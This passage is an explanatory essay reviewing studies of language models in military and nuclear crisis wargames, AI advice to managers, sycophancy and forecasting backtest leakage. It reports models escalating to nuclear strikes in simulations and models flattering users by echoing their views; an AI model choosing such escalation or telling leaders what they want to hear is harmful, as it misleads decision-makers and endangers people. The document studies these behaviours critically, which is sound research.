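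Each action received a score for how escalatory it was, from −2 for a peace move to 4 for posturing, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear attack. Every model's scores rose early on, and none had fallen significantly by the end. GPT-3.5's average went from 10.15 to 26.02 even when the game began without a conflict. About 0.2% of its actions were nuclear launches, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 that had not yet had safety training chose nuclear attacks about 7% of the time, once giving the reason "We have it! Let's use it."

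The scale makes escalation look more likely. A peace move cancels only half of one act of posturing, so a nation that does one of each every day gets a positive score. Rivera and colleagues also tried two other scales. Every model kept building up its forces although it could have disarmed, and that finding doesn't depend on the scale.

A short instruction can greatly reduce escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) replayed the version without a conflict using a small model from the French company Mistral. When they told it to write down ways to reduce the risk before acting, its average escalation score fell from 6.37 to 2.76, and it stopped using nuclear weapons. Making its output less random cut the score by almost as much. They also point out that the game doesn't measure whether a nation achieved its goals, so a government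 that gave up everything it was supposed to defend could still get an excellent score.

### 214 experts in the Taiwan Strait

For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), the study that included people, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 experts with backgrounds in the armed forces, intelligence, government or academia, and divided them into 48 teams. In the game, Chinese militia vessels confront an American aircraft carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. The president's priorities are, in order, to protect American personnel, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. Each team first recommends a response and sets rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then misfires and causes Chinese casualties, and the team has to decide what to do next.

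Each LLM simulated whole teams in 80 games, writing out their discussion before choosing their actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for 10 actions and GPT-4o for 9.

A match here means only that the researchers found no statistically significant difference. If half of the human teams chose an action, a model's rate would have to differ by roughly

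1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 48 + 0.25 ÷ 80) ≈ 18 percentage points

before it counted as different. The number of matches also gives every action the same importance. GPT-3.5 had the most matches, but it was more likely than the other two models to fire at Chinese vessels and to let the weapon work fully automatically. It fired more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalation.

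The study measures how much the models differ from experts. It doesn't show which of them decided better, so the newer models' lower agreement isn't evidence of worse judgement. Lamparth and colleagues designed the game so that no action, including doing nothing, is best. A team's choices in the first move also don't change the situation in the second, so nobody learns where those choices would have led.

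The experts were often aggressive. Of the human teams that made an aggressive first move, 94% were aggressive again in the second, and 65% of those that first tried to calm things down then became aggressive. The figures for GPT-4o were 100% and 86%. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 became more aggressive when they simulated a discussion before choosing, which brought their behaviour closer to that of the experts.

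Being unlike people was clearly a fault in one respect, because the researchers had asked the models to simulate human teams and they did it badly. The simulated players made short statements and hardly ever disagreed, which the paper calls "farcical harmony". Describing every player as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to what the team did. A staff could not have used these models to find out how a different set of leaders would react.

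### Asking the same question again

Both of these games gave the models a menu of actions. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) used a modified version of the Taiwan game in which five models answered in their own words. It asked each model the same question 20 times and scored how much every pair of answers differed, from about 0 for identical texts to 1 for unrelated ones. In a trial on other texts, replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, reordering the words 0.17 and changing the meaning 0.37. The study took 0.25 as the point where two answers differ in substance.

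All five models were inconsistent by this standard, and some pairs of recommendations had little or nothing in common. Even with the randomness in a model's output turned off, rewording the question without changing its meaning could alter most models' answers more than the randomness had.

These models lacked consistency, which was one of the main advantages Meehl's formulas had over clinicians. But 20 officers would also give 20 different answers, and no officers took part for comparison. Variation matters most when some of the answers would be disastrous, since varied advice may all be good where several responses are reasonable.

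In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy and asked each question five times. On the questions about escalation, a model's five answers all matched only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others, which a leader who asked only once would not see.

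### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In the best-known of these studies, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to destroying the enemy's cities. Random accidents sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more severe one.

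Over 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight concessions, not even a symbolic one. The mildest action any model took was to return to pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7% of choices. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and threatened or used nuclear weapons far more readily.

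Accounts of the study disagree about its most quoted number. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to signals, but on the same page Payne says that 95% of games saw tactical nuclear use. The paper contains both figures, and each fits 20 games out of 21. In 95% of games, both sides at least announced that they were considering nuclear weapons. In 95%, at least one side also reached level 450 on the ladder, which Payne labels "tactical use". But two of the levels above 450 are only threats:

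| Level | Action | Nuclear attack? |
|---|---|---|
| 450 | Tactical strike on a military target | Yes |
| 575 | Strike on a military base in the enemy's homeland | Yes |
| 725 | Several tactical strikes | Yes |
| 850 | Threat to destroy major cities | No |
| 950 | Final warning before a strategic strike | No |
| 1000 | Attack on the capital and population centres | Yes |

A game in which one side threatened to destroy cities but never fired would therefore count as nuclear use. Payne mentions that such threats came before any nuclear use three times. If these were three separate games and nobody fired later, nuclear weapons were used in 17 of the 21 games, or 81%. So 95% is an upper limit on the share of games with actual use, though the real share was probably still high. Full-scale nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times accidents raised GPT-5.2's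 already extreme choices to the top level.

These results look very different from those of Jensen and colleagues, whose models chose nuclear use in under 2% of escalation answers and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. Part of the difference is arithmetic. Payne's games had an average of about 31 decisions each. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, the share of games with at least one would be

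1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%.

A real crisis also involves many decisions, so a small risk in each can add up to a large one. The rest of the difference probably comes from how the studies were designed, since Payne's models had an opponent and something to win, while those in the benchmark answered single questions.

### How to win Payne's game

No people played Payne's game, so nobody knows whether people would have been more restrained than the models. The rules also reward escalation. Each turn, the side that chose the higher escalation level gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two levels, and a large enough lead wins outright. A player who makes a concession therefore loses territory unless the opponent concedes more. The models couldn't see the numbers attached to each level, but they could see territory change hands.

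The scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, backing down would cost the player its allies. Another included the warning, "The side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate." The scenarios with deadlines also had different stories from those without, as Payne acknowledges, so the deadline may not be the only reason GPT-5.2 changed its behaviour.

When GPT-5.2 played against itself, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond saying that it was considering nuclear weapons. Most people would call this one of the best outcomes in the tournament, but it was scored as a narrow defeat for the side that had lost a little territory. Claude escalated steadily and won all six of its no-deadline games against other models. The models that escalated were often playing well under the game's scoring rules.

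### Goals or training text?

Researchers disagree about why the models escalate. Rivera and colleagues suggested in 2024 that scholars of international relations write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down, and that models learn this emphasis from their work. Panda and Reddie develop the argument in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026). The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Officials express their doubts in private, so those doubts are missing from the public text used to train models.

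In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, propose that AI players escalate because of the game's objectives. They set up a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, and let the AI players set their own goals and describe their moves freely. The players avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. When League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. When they then ordered Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear.

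League and Dawson acknowledge that their few runs can't decide between the two explanations. One reason is that a difference between versions could be luck. Suppose they had played the second and third versions three times each, with no nuclear use in the second and nuclear use every time in the third. There are 20 ways to distribute three nuclear games among six, and two of them separate the versions perfectly, so even a split this clear would come up by chance 2 ÷ 20 = 10% of the time.

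More runs would fix that problem but not another one. Their game differed from Payne's in two ways at once:

| | Players choose from a menu | Players describe their own moves |
|---|---|---|
| Players set their own goals | Not tested in either study | League and Dawson's first two versions: no war |
| The game sets a goal | Payne: nearly universal nuclear escalation | League and Dawson's third version: nuclear use |

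The empty cell matters most for explaining Payne's results. If models did not escalate there, the goals would be the likely cause of the escalation he found. If they did, a menu full of military options might be enough to cause it. League and Dawson propose testing all four combinations with a single model and a few hundred runs. That number is about right, because the formula for comparing two rates gives about 78 runs per combination, or 314 in total, to distinguish a 40% rate of nuclear use from a 20% rate.

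That experiment couldn't rule out the training text as an explanation, because it used a single model trained on one set of text. A model might act with restraint until someone gives it a goal, then pursue that goal in the way its training text suggests. To test this, researchers could train two copies of a model on different text, one with much more writing about restraint, and have both play the same game with the same goals.

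Some results support the training-text explanation. Jensen and colleagues ran the same scenarios with the models advising different countries. The models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States, presumably because of how their training text describes each country. Some of that difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear policies. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which Jensen and colleagues cite, found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

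Later stages of training matter too. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 was restrained because human raters rewarded cautious answers during training, and that this restraint could break down when the model faces defeat. The GPT-4 version without such training behaved violently, which fits this idea, but it was also worse at following instructions in general. These explanations could all be true, and Elbaum and Panter's results show that a few dozen words in the prompt can change the outcome even when the model and its national goals stay the same.

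### When is escalation a mistake?

A decision to escalate isn't bad just because it is aggressive, or because an expert would have done something else. It is bad if another option offered better prospects, given what the leader knew and valued. Suppose that backing down costs a country 10 units of whatever its leaders care about, and that a nuclear war costs 10,000. A threat will either make the opponent give way at no cost or lead to war. The threat is then the better choice only if the chance of war is below

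10 ÷ 10,000 = 0.1%.

In Payne's game, a defeat counts the same whether it comes from a concession or a nuclear strike. A player loses no more by going to war than by backing down, so almost any threat is worth making. A model that plays the game well could therefore give terrible advice to a real president.

There have been too few nuclear crises to show whether a particular threat carries a risk of war above or below 0.1%. By the rule of three, it would take about 3,000 similar threats without a war to show that the risk is below 0.1%. Payne also notes that nuclear restraint since 1945 may partly reflect luck. We have seen only crises that ended without nuclear use, so leaders may be less restrained under extreme pressure than the record suggests.

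Researchers can identify some bad judgements without knowing the risk of war. An adviser who fires more often after hearing that the president wants to avoid escalation is judging badly, unless protecting the crew required it. Predictions of the opponent's next move are also easy to check. Claude's predictions in Payne's games were off by an average of 85 points on the ladder, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. In two games, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2 tended not to follow through on its threats, just before GPT-5.2 launched a devastating attack. People might have made the same mistake, but Payne has no human predictions to compare with the models'.

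Human players are an imperfect standard too, because people behave differently in games than in office. League and Dawson write that games give players a strong bias towards action. In 1983 the American wargame Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange that shocked its participants, according to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025). That year a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, received a warning of an American missile attack. He reasoned that a real attack would almost certainly be much larger and chose not to recommend retaliation. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* calls it "anyone's guess" whether an AI system would have done the same. Testing today's models on his situation would be a poor test, because their training data probably includes how it ended. League and Dawson saw a similar problem in their Napoleonic wargames, where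 the AI playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever else had happened.

A model's results can also be less independent of human wargames than they look. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay describes simulations of detailed conflicts, such as a war over Taiwan in 2030. The model tended to use nuclear weapons first when a side was about to lose a regional war, not when its survival was at stake, and it usually kept the strikes limited. Keay had reached similar conclusions from exercises with human players. However, he had given the model military doctrine and insights from wargames, which may explain some of the agreement.

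Payne compares AI players in a game with real leaders since 1945, so any difference could come from the players or from the gap between games and reality. Having security experts play his 21 games under the same rules would separate these explanations. If the experts also reached nuclear strikes in most games, the tournament would be evidence more about the game than about machines. If they avoided nuclear strikes where the models had not, without giving up what they had to defend, that would be the first good evidence from a crisis wargame that the machines' judgement was worse.

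## Do leaders decide better when a machine advises them?

Most of the studies so far compare machines' decisions with people's, but leaders more often use a machine as an adviser and make the final decision themselves. A firm deciding whether to buy an AI tool needs to know whether its managers decide better with it than without it. To decide whether managers should have the final say, the firm also needs to know whether they decide better with the tool than the tool does on its own. Managers can easily make better decisions with the tool's advice than without it and still do worse than the tool alone.

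### Better than the person, worse than the machine

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment that shows how this happens. People worked on several tasks with the advice of an AI system, and the researchers kept its accuracy the same for each task. The last two rows below are estimates that assume the person and the AI make their mistakes independently:

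| | Spotting fake hotel reviews | Identifying birds in pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 55% | 81% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| Person with AI advice | 69% | 90% |
| Cases where only one of the two is right: share the advised person gets right | 60% | 86% |
| The same cases: share right by always siding with the stronger of the two | 69% | 61% |

Advice matters most when only one of the two, the person or the machine, is right, because the person then has to work out which. With the hotel reviews, people would have chosen better by always siding with the AI. The advice raised their accuracy by 14 percentage points, but they were still 4 points less accurate than the machine. With the birds, they chose well enough to be more accurate than both the machine and people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust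 their own opinion.

Their paper combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, with almost entirely different studies. The differences are in standard deviations:

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Advised people compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
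| Advised people compared with the better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, the 2026 figures mean that a randomly chosen score from people with machine advice would beat one from people without it about 65% of the time. It would beat a score from whichever does better alone, the people or the machine, only about 40% of the time.

Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and these may be unusual. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. Using the better of two measured scores as the benchmark also makes it slightly too high, because luck partly determines which score is higher. But if the two were equally good and each score came from 50 people, this would add only about 0.08 standard deviations, too little to explain a gap of 0.35.

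In the 2024 results, people and AI together did better than either alone by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better than the AI, but did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. The Kickstarter tournament fits this pattern, since averaging in the best investor's forecast made the best model's forecast worse. Leaving the final choice to a person therefore tends to reduce accuracy more as machines improve at a task.

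Most of these experiments used tasks unlike strategic decisions. About 85% of the 2024 results came from tasks in which people picked from a fixed set of answers, such as labelling a picture. When people had to create something, the combination of person and machine scored 0.19 higher than the better of the two alone, although the data are also consistent with no difference. Drafting options for a market entry is probably more like these creative tasks than like labelling a picture.

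### Real profits in Kenya

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) tested AI advice with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs who ran fast-food joints, poultry farms, internet shops and similar small firms. The median owner was 26 and had been in business for a year. The researchers randomly gave some owners an assistant built on GPT-4, which they could message on WhatsApp, and gave the others a standard business guide. Over the next two months, the owners reported their revenue and profit in four surveys.

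On average, the assistant made no detectable difference. The estimated effect was 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.16. But owners whose businesses performed below the median before the trial did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those above the median did about 15% better. The gain is less certain because its interval just includes zero.

The researchers' working paper originally attributed the difference to the weaker owners asking for help with harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, instead attributes it to which advice the owners chose to follow, since neither their questions nor the answers seemed to account for it. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, all the owners received both generic suggestions,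 such as cutting prices or advertising more, and ideas suited to their own business, but the weaker owners were more likely to act on the generic ones.

Advice to cut prices can sound sensible and still do damage. An owner who buys a product for 80 shillings and sells it for 100 earns 20 on each sale. At a price of 90 she earns 10, so she must sell twice as many to keep the same profit. Someone who knows her customers may see at once that they won't buy that many.

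This explanation is plausible and matches what Vaccaro and colleagues suspect about the bird pictures, but it has less support than the main result. The researchers assigned the assistant at random, but the owners chose which advice to follow, and weak businesses may differ in other ways that make any change risky. The trial also had no businesses run by GPT-4 alone, so it can't show whether the owners' choices improved on the machine's.

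A newer trial of 515 fast-growing start-ups, *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026), found much larger effects, but it tested the effect of case studies about using AI rather than access to AI itself. All the firms received access to leading models and technical training, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. A randomly chosen group also saw case studies of firms that had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general business practice. The firms that saw the case studies found 44% more uses for AI, mainly in product development and strategy, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others.

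Because both groups had AI, the trial measures the value of knowing where to use it. The revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, so the 1.9 figure may depend on a few very successful firms and which group they happened to be in.

### Executives forecast a share price

The Kenyan owners were mostly young and inexperienced. *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) tested about 300 managers and executives. Each looked at a chart of recent share prices for the chip-maker Nvidia and privately forecast the price one month ahead. Half then discussed the share with colleagues in small groups, and half consulted ChatGPT. Everyone could then revise their forecast.

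Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, reports that the ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by an average of $5.11 and the discussion groups lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' revised forecasts turned out to be less accurate than their original ones, while the discussion groups' revised forecasts were more accurate.

The result for accuracy is fragile because every forecast concerned the same share. Lower forecasts were more accurate over the test period, but if Nvidia had risen sharply, the ChatGPT users' higher forecasts would have been more accurate than their colleagues'. Three hundred people's forecasts for one share provide plenty of evidence about how advice changes opinions, but very little about whether it generally improves them.

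The shift towards optimism doesn't depend on what Nvidia's share price did next, and other research helps to explain it. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that language models overestimate how much recent trends in share prices will continue. Their forecasts were also too optimistic and their ranges of likely results too narrow. The executives had just seen a chart showing a large rise in Nvidia's share price, and their version of ChatGPT had no live market data that might have given reason for caution.

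Parra-Moyano and colleagues also conclude that ChatGPT made the executives overconfident, since more of them gave forecasts with decimals. That is a rough measure, because a person who copies $142.35 from a screen may be no surer of it than one who writes $140. The study could have tested confidence directly by asking each executive for a range they thought was 90% likely to contain the price.

### When people follow a wrong answer

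In a laboratory experiment at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, Shaw and Nave (2026) measured confidence better and controlled when the machine gave wrong answers. The experiment, reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

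In the first of three studies, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult an assistant built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to about half of the questions and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation for each. People who had the assistant consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time.

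This is evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, but it overstates the harm. People consulted the assistant and followed its advice on only about 42% (0.528 × 0.798) of all the questions where its answer was wrong. People working alone got just 45.8% of the questions right, so many would have chosen the tempting wrong answer without help. With the assistant, people got 31.5% right when it was wrong, so its bad advice lowered their accuracy by about 14 percentage points.

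When the assistant was right, people got 71.0% of the questions right. If it is right with probability *q*, having it available therefore helps on average when

71.0q + 31.5(1 − q) > 45.8,

which means when *q* is above about 36%. An assistant that was right 90% of the time would raise people's score to about 67% if they used it in the same way. That is much better than 46%, and much worse than the 90% they would get by copying every answer. People in this experiment trusted the machine too much when it was wrong, but with a very good machine, the bigger loss would come from not consulting it.

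The effect on confidence is more worrying for a board. People with the assistant were 77% confident in their answers on average, compared with 65% for those without it, although half of the assistant's answers were wrong. Their confidence didn't fall significantly when, by chance, they received more wrong answers. In the third study, bad advice still lowered accuracy even though Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and told them after each question whether they were right, which is quicker and clearer feedback than executives usually get.

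People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong answers, and those who trusted AI more were more likely to follow them. However, anyone can check the puzzles' answers with a little arithmetic, so these results may not apply to executives deciding whether to enter a market.

Military writers also worry about long-term effects. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that commanders develop intuition by making decisions, so officers who routinely defer to a machine will never acquire the judgement they need to correct it. Shaw and Nave cite research in which doctors who repeatedly relied on AI during endoscopies became worse at diagnosing without it. Nobody has shown the same for commanders, and Brittain-Hale and Soldaat offer no new data. They also write that the benefit of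 combining people and AI disappears when people accept its output without checking. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which they cite, didn't find this. Where the AI was better than the people, they would have done better on average by accepting all its answers.

### Advice that agrees with the asker

A machine can also give a leader bad advice by agreeing too readily. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. The resulting flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, makes a model's agreement weaker evidence that the leader is right.

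Suppose a board thinks there is a 60% chance that buying a rival is the right choice, and consults a model whose own opinion is right 70% of the time. If the model recommends buying, the chance rises to 78%. Now suppose that half the time the model simply repeats the board's view. A recommendation to buy then raises the chance only to 66%. A recommendation not to buy lowers the chance to 39% in both cases, because the model never gives one when it is repeating the board's view. A board can avoid much of the problem by not revealing which option it prefers.

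Ozturk Birim and colleagues gave four models three flawed instructions to see whether they would object. One defined success for a worldwide cure for loneliness as reaching 100 users in the first month. Another required a firm to convert half of its customers from bottles to tubes without selling fewer bottles. The third told the model to invent the cause of an accident. Claude 4.5 Sonnet objected to all three, and DeepSeek 3.2 Chat objected to none. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the target of 100 users but refused to invent a cause.

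The models accepted the flaw in five of these 12 answers, but one scenario for each flaw is far too few to rank them. The scoring is also debatable. Ozturk Birim and colleagues call the instruction about bottles mathematically impossible, yet a firm could meet it by finding new bottle customers. GPT-5.1 noticed the conflict and adjusted the goals to make them workable. The researchers count this as only a weak challenge, though many managers would want an adviser to do it.

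The same study found that advice improves once people clear up the ambiguities, which is a reason to involve them before the machine answers. The average score for respecting the stated constraints rose from 3.15 to 4.53 out of 5, but clearer constraints are easier to respect, so part of this gain is almost automatic. In the published example, about an AI companion that made its users emotionally dependent, Gemini recommended the same option before and after the clarification but gave better reasons the second time.

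Advice based on guesses scored about the same as advice based on facts for how easily a manager could act on it, so a manager can't tell the two apart by how practical they sound.

### A year in the boardroom

Unlike these experiments, *When AI Gets a Board Seat* (Stadler and Reeves, 2025) reports on a leadership team making its own strategic decisions. From October 2023, researchers from Warwick Business School and the BCG Henderson Institute, the consultancy BCG's research arm, brought ChatGPT into executive meetings at Giesswein, an Austrian maker of wool shoes with $85 million in revenue. During that year the company decided to close its Austrian factories and outsource all production, sell a sewing factory in Slovakia, and enter the American market.

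The researchers tried ChatGPT before, during and after discussions. The executives found its answers clichéd when the researchers simply entered the agenda or the executives' questions, but very helpful when someone with experience in strategy, though no special knowledge of the firm, guided the conversation. The main benefit, which nobody had expected, came from the tool being slow and awkward. The interruptions made a team that had worked together for decades stop and think, especially about closing the factories.

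The team also came to rely on ChatGPT's long lists. Before one announcement, it listed many points to consider but left out the legal ones. Stadler and Reeves think the executives might normally have raised these themselves, but the list looked complete. This kind of automation bias is hard to catch because the reader sees nothing to disagree with. Executives could write their own list before they see the machine's, although nobody tested that at Giesswein.

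These were real strategic decisions, but the evidence that AI improved them is weak. The researchers had no comparison group and judged success by interviewing the two brothers who run the firm. The most useful sessions included an experienced strategist as well as the AI, and a human adviser who interrupted with awkward questions might have helped just as much. BCG sells strategic advice, so it has an interest in the finding that the tool needs a skilled operator.

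### What a human reviewer can add

A firm may want a person to approve every major decision for accountability, but that person improves the decision only by changing the machine's answer for the better. They can do this by catching errors that are easier to spot than to avoid. For example, a finance director could quickly spot the missing growth in the memo for the German grocery chain. She can't check a forecast of demand in Poland that way, so her changes could easily make it worse.

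A reviewer can also know something the machine doesn't. Suppose an AI system makes the right call on 70% of possible acquisitions. In one case in ten, the chief executive has learned a decisive fact in private, for example that the target's best engineers are about to leave. In those cases she is right 90% of the time and the system 50%. If she overrules it only there, the firm gains

0.1 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 4 percentage points.

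But people tend to see such exceptions too often, as they did with Meehl's formulas. If she also insists on her own view in another 20% of cases, where she is right half the time and the system 72% of the time, the firm loses

0.2 × (0.72 − 0.5) ≈ 4 percentage points,

and her knowledge has gained it nothing. The reviewer needs to know when her information matters, much as the Kenyan owners needed to know which advice suited their business.

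Dividing the work between a person and a machine may be safer than having the person review all of it. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, though the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. For an acquisition, the chief executive could supply the private facts and the firm's priorities at the start and leave the forecast to the machine. Her final review would then matter most for facts that she can't put into words or isn't allowed to share.

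## Does a machine's track record hold for its next decision?

A firm that leaves forecasts to a machine relies on the machine's track record, the list of its past choices or forecasts with their results. A machine's list can be much longer than a person's, because researchers can test a model on a thousand past mergers in an afternoon. But the model's training data may include how those mergers ended, and its developer will probably withdraw the model before anyone knows how the next merger turns out.

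### When the model has already read the answer

A model trained in 2026 has been trained on accounts of most of the large mergers and wars of the last century, including their results. Testing it on past cases (a backtest) may therefore measure its memory instead of its judgement. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether economic growth would exceed 2.5% in particular quarters. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for quarters after. For quarters after its real training cutoff, where it had no answers to remember, it was right 40% of the time. There were fewer than ten such quarters, so the 40% is a rough figure, but 98% is far too high for a forecaster that doesn't already know the results.

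*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested similar instructions on nine models and 477 forecasting questions. Telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 removed 48% of their advantage on questions whose outcomes they had probably read. The instruction removed 91% of the advantage on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the press covers elections and wars heavily. The models' written reasoning didn't reveal the problem. Models trained to reason at length respected the cutoff in 98.8% of their explanations, yet they kept a larger advantage than the other models.

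A comparison of two models suggests that older questions are not simply easier. On questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training covered that period, had a Brier score of 0.136 (lower is better), while GPT-5.1, whose training did not, scored 0.204. On later questions that neither model's training covered, GPT-5.1 was slightly ahead.

Even a partial memory of the outcome makes a model's forecasts look better than they are. Suppose that, without leaked information, a model would have given a 40% chance to an event that happened, for a Brier score of (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36, where lower is better. If leaked text moves its forecast halfway to the right answer, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, which is 75% of the possible improvement. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) derives this rule and shows that the gain is largest for surprising outcomes. If a coup happened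 and the model would have given it a 10% chance, moving halfway to the right answer improves the score by 0.61. If the model would have given it a 90% chance, the improvement is less than 0.01. Leakage therefore makes backtests overstate a model's skill most on the shocks that boards and general staffs most want to foresee.

An executive who judges a famous old merger has the same problem, because they already know how it ended. But executives made the choices in their own track records before the results existed, so those records contain no leakage. Researchers can also find an obscure case that an executive has never heard of. Finding an unfamiliar case is harder with a model, because nobody can list everything in its training data.

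### Remedies for leakage, and how they fail

The simplest remedy is to test a model only on events after its training cutoff. But Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that developers publish cutoffs as a guide for users and don't guarantee them. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 answered that it had no information about a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents that November. When the instructions gave its cutoff as November, it supplied the correct date. The answer may have been a guess, because newspapers had discussed the visit in October. Using only events after the model's release is safer, but leaves fewer events to test it on.

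Models that search the web can also find the answer there. Researchers often try to prevent this by restricting searches to pages from before a certain date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this method on nearly 400 forecasting questions in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. For 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained major information from after the date. A 2016 article, for example, had a sidebar about a North Korean missile launch in December 2023. Another page had a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran up to 2025. The timeline showed no war before 2024, which answered a question about whether there would be one.

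The researchers then gave a model different sets of pages for 93 questions. Its Brier score was 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that gave strong or direct clues, so nearly all the apparent benefit of searching came from leaks. This was a worst case, because the researchers chose questions for which the search had found a page with the answer.

The choice of questions can give answers away too. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can work out that the answer is no, because the researchers already have the answer and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. *OracleProto* (2026) adds that researchers who write a question after the event may word it in a way that presupposes the outcome.

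Another remedy is masking, which removes names, dates and other identifying details, as in the battery simulation, but models can often still identify the company. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o a masked transcript in which managers discussed production delays and their retail division. It correctly named the furniture company Ethan Allen, the quarter and the year. It also recognised every masked call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models masked company news and asked them to pick the company from four in the same industry. The models picked the right one in 62% to 74% of cases, against a baseline of 28%. If they recognised some companies and guessed the rest, they recognised about half to two-thirds.

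Famous strategic decisions are probably even easier to recognise, since few crises resemble the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Researchers can mask a case more thoroughly by paraphrasing the whole text, one of the methods that *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) describes. But a strategist needs the details that make a case unusual, and thorough masking may remove them.

Researchers can also train models only on text from before a certain date. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) uses a series of models with the same design and size but different cutoffs, so that a jump in accuracy at a model's own cutoff suggests memorization. This works well for studying leakage, but it can't rule out memorization in a commercial model whose training data includes the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie add that a model with an early enough cutoff would be too outdated to represent a current one.

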